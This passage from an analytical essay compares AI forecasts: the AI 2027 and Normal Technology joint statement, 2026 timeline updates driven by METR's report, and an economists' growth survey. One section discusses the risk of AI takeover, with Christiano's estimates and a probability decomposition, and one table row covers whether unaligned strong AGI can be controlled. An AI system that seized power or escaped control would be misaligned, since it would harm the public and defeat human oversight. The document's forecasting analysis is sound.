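If the danger arises during development, policy has to apply to development. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse a cap on how quickly a company may scale up a technology, in development or deployment. This is a legal limit, unlike the practical obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor call speed limits. The regulator raises the cap as evidence of safety arrives, from use or simply with time. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives society the best guaranteed result in their model, even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm. Going slowly also gives safety researchers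 time to reduce the danger. But the regulator has to see how far the company has scaled up the technology, even inside the company's laboratory.

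## Forecasts of AI's spread and effects

In July 2025 some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* met at a two-day workshop to find their strongest disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, didn't find any. That November the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which sets out what they agreed on. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* wrote it with Narayanan and Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology*.

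### The joint statement

They agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, industries will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust AI systems, and most people whose tasks disappear can probably move to other tasks. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade, because it would adapt to any new task better than people could.

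All five consider alignment unsolved and think nobody should give an AI system enough power to cause a catastrophe if its aims turn out to be wrong. They think AI's spread through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about its risks by using it. They also agree that very rapid AI improvement in secret inside a company would be dangerous, perhaps catastrophic.

The *AI 2027* team conceded that nearly every system short of strong AGI would diffuse gradually, though a footnote adds that AI might stop being normal a little earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within the decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". That condition is much easier to test than the "very weak claim" about chains of causes in their guide.

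Both sides now expect slow change before strong AGI and abnormal change if strong AGI comes soon, so much of the argument about diffusion has become an argument about capability. They still disagree about several things.

| Disputed point | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of strong AGI | More likely than not within a decade | Not soon, because it needs a long period of learning from the real world |
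| AI that fully automates AI research | Capabilities rise very quickly | Other bottlenecks, such as real-world data, limit the gains |
| AI that books a flight as dependably as a travel agent | Plausible within five years, probable within ten | Likely to take much longer |
| Controlling strong AGI without aligning it | Likely to fail as AI becomes more superhuman | Other controls can do much of the work |

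Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that, for at least the next 50 years, people will outperform the best AI in many jobs.

### The predictions against the events of 2026

The five predicted that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about jobs looks right so far, since employment had changed only modestly by late 2026, but the one about scientific discovery already looks wrong for mathematics.

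Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an AI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of the most famous open questions in mathematics. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge solved another in November by proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The prediction can be right only if "independently" is defined strictly or mathematics doesn't count as science. Someone defending a strict definition could point out that Alpöge worked on the second proof and that both problems were famous long before AI existed. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. But many human scientists spend their careers on questions that other people asked, and we usually still credit them with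 discoveries.

These results provide almost no direct evidence about diffusion, because a proof can be correct without any customers or any firm reorganising. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That was too long for anyone to read, but the computer's check meant that people didn't have to trust the AI. A hospital can't check a treatment plan that way, so mathematics is close to the easiest possible case for turning an AI's capability into a useful result.

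The mathematical results may matter indirectly, through AI research. Patel argues that this research suits AI even better than mathematics does, because an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model, which it can measure, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true. If he is right, the mathematical results make recursive self-improvement more likely, which Narayanan already treats as the main exception to his framework.

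In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The agents' failure to make progress on two unpublished research questions supports this view, though that test used the models of mid-2026.

Another agreed prediction may be failing. The joint statement says that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, "but not dramatically so", because something else would become the bottleneck. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to the doubling that Anthropic calls dramatic. If the estimate holds, the *AI 2027* team conceded too much by agreeing to this prediction in 2025.

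### Dates for very capable AI

Forecasters now use several different milestones. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI so capable that the company would rather do its research with AI alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually every task, which is close to strong AGI.

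In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median dates for strong AGI of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By that November, the dates had slipped to 2030, 2035 and 2033. A year later, each *AI 2027* author's date for AI that beats top experts was between September 2027 and September 2028, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026). Lifland's median had moved more than six years earlier in twelve months.

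One of the simpler methods behind these dates shows how they can move so far. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project started from the factor U by which AI speeds up programming at AI companies. It assumed that U − 1, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles every d months until U reaches U*, the value for an automated coder:

months to wait = d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for U, 20 for U* and five months for the doubling time, d, which give a wait of about 21 months, until the spring of 2028. If AI was speeding programmers up by only 1.2 times, near the top of what METR's second trial had found, the wait is about 33 months. If U is 2 but d is 3.5 months, the wait is 15 months. Reasonable disagreements about U and d, which nobody has measured well, can therefore move the date by a year and a half.

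The November change came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed, so AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a result that high was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and they say they haven't worked out why their model was wrong.

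The 1.7 is itself uncertain. With METR's full range for the overall speed, the same sum gives anything from about 1.1 to 2.5.

Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, thinks people have moved their forecast dates too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR's evidence is about automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field, because that may need data from outside AI research. METR's report has no evidence on that step. This is a strong objection to forecasts of AI that beats top experts in every field, but a much weaker one to forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher.

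Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence the same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that he expected it by 2030, and AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. His explanation for why uptake has been slow hasn't changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says it is totally wrong to think that a model such as GPT-6 can already automate white-collar work, because current models still can't learn as workers do. But he now thinks automated research will supply the missing abilities sooner.

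Ege Erdil, who helped build the models of explosive growth and now works at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a discussion with Kokotajlo on 27 November, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself explosively over the next three years using a fixed supply of computing power, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's date is later mainly because he doubts that the necessary capabilities will arrive so soon, not because he expects slow diffusion.

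### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. They assigned probabilities to three levels of AI capability in 2030, then forecast the economy at each level.

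In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents also had to take into account that regulation and other obstacles could delay its use.

| Economists' forecasts for the United States | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
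|---|---|---|
| Probability of this scenario | – | 14% |
| Yearly GDP growth by 2050 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work in 2050 | 58% | 55% |

The typical economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year even with AI that outperforms people at most work. Their 80 percent range in that scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent, far below the 30 percent in the explosive-growth models. They attributed about half of the fall in the workforce, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the reasons economists gave included the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres.

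Karger and colleagues calculated that the experts' disagreement came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how soon it would arrive. If we raise the economists' probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and change nothing else, their growth forecast rises only from 2.5 to about 2.9 percent. The survey closed before the mathematical results and METR's report, but those events alone would not bring most of these economists close to Kokotajlo's view.

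AI company employees also had a median growth forecast of 2.5 percent, which is surprising because some of their chief executives predict much faster growth.

### Speed and catastrophe in the same forecast

Asking the same people about both beliefs would give the best evidence of how the two are linked. Some of the economists mentioned existential risk, social collapse or war when explaining their growth forecasts, but the study's main questions were about capabilities, the economy and policy. The institute also runs a three-year panel on AI, described in *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's experts expect major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast those effects will come.

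Individual forecasters give a clearer view. Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training models on human feedback, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He also puts the chance of AI taking over within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If a takeover requires such a system, these figures are related by

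chance of takeover = chance that the system arrives × chance of takeover if it does

If the risk of takeover is 10 percent and the chance of the system arriving within a year is 33 percent, then the risk of takeover given arrival is about 30 percent. Someone who agreed with Christiano about that 30 percent, but saw only a 3 percent chance of the system arriving within a year, would put the risk of takeover below 1 percent. Their estimates would differ because they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, though they would seem to disagree about how dangerous it is.

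This is probably one reason alarm and short timelines go together. But the equation uses dates for a capability and doesn't include how fast businesses adopt AI. Erdil's views show that a person can hold one belief without the other. He helped make the case for explosive growth after automation, yet he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone within the next few years. He and Kokotajlo also disagree about how well very powerful AI would treat people. Among well-known forecasters, he comes fairly close to combining fast diffusion with low risk, at least in the near term.

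### What the forecasts are worth

Many people who shortened their timelines in November 2026 were reacting to the same report, whose most informative evidence Anthropic had redacted. Their agreement is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one well-informed opinion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks why they needed METR to tell them what AI companies had been saying for months. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

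Small differences in a question's wording can also affect forecasts more than differences in belief do. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time needed for deployment, but respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The 69-year gap between such similar questions is a good reason not to take either date literally.

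Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Only the third claim is about diffusion, and it has the least evidence.

Few of the important forecasts have come due, but in those that have, most people underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

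In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. By August, their group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent. The scenario's forecasts about society were less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey measure of public concern had hardly changed. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was also weaker on society than on AI progress.

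### What would change forecasters' minds

| Who | Observation | What they would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People develop and deploy strong AGI by about 2035 | The normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful |
| Sarma and colleagues | AI completes software projects of several weeks alone, or substantially automates over half of AI research | Long timelines need revising |
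| AI Futures Project | Progress runs at 60 percent of the scenario's pace, not 75 | An automated coder arrives in early 2028, not mid-2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Nobody slows down, yet nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2028 | A surprise, though not a shock |

Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep giving new models open-ended research projects to get early warning of recursive self-improvement. Patel writes that Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. That is about halfway to the threshold that Sarma and colleagues suggest, if leading work means much the same as automating it. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts can be checked sooner. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and robots that fold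 laundry at roughly human speed.

Nearly all of these observations concern capability. The economists' conditional forecasts are a better test of diffusion because they are predictions of growth once AI can do most work. If AI reaches the rapid scenario by 2030 and American growth is still 3 or 4 percent in the late 2030s, the forecast of slow economic change will have held up under the conditions most likely to prove it wrong. Sustained growth of 10 percent would show that most of the economists were wrong about how much such AI could raise growth.
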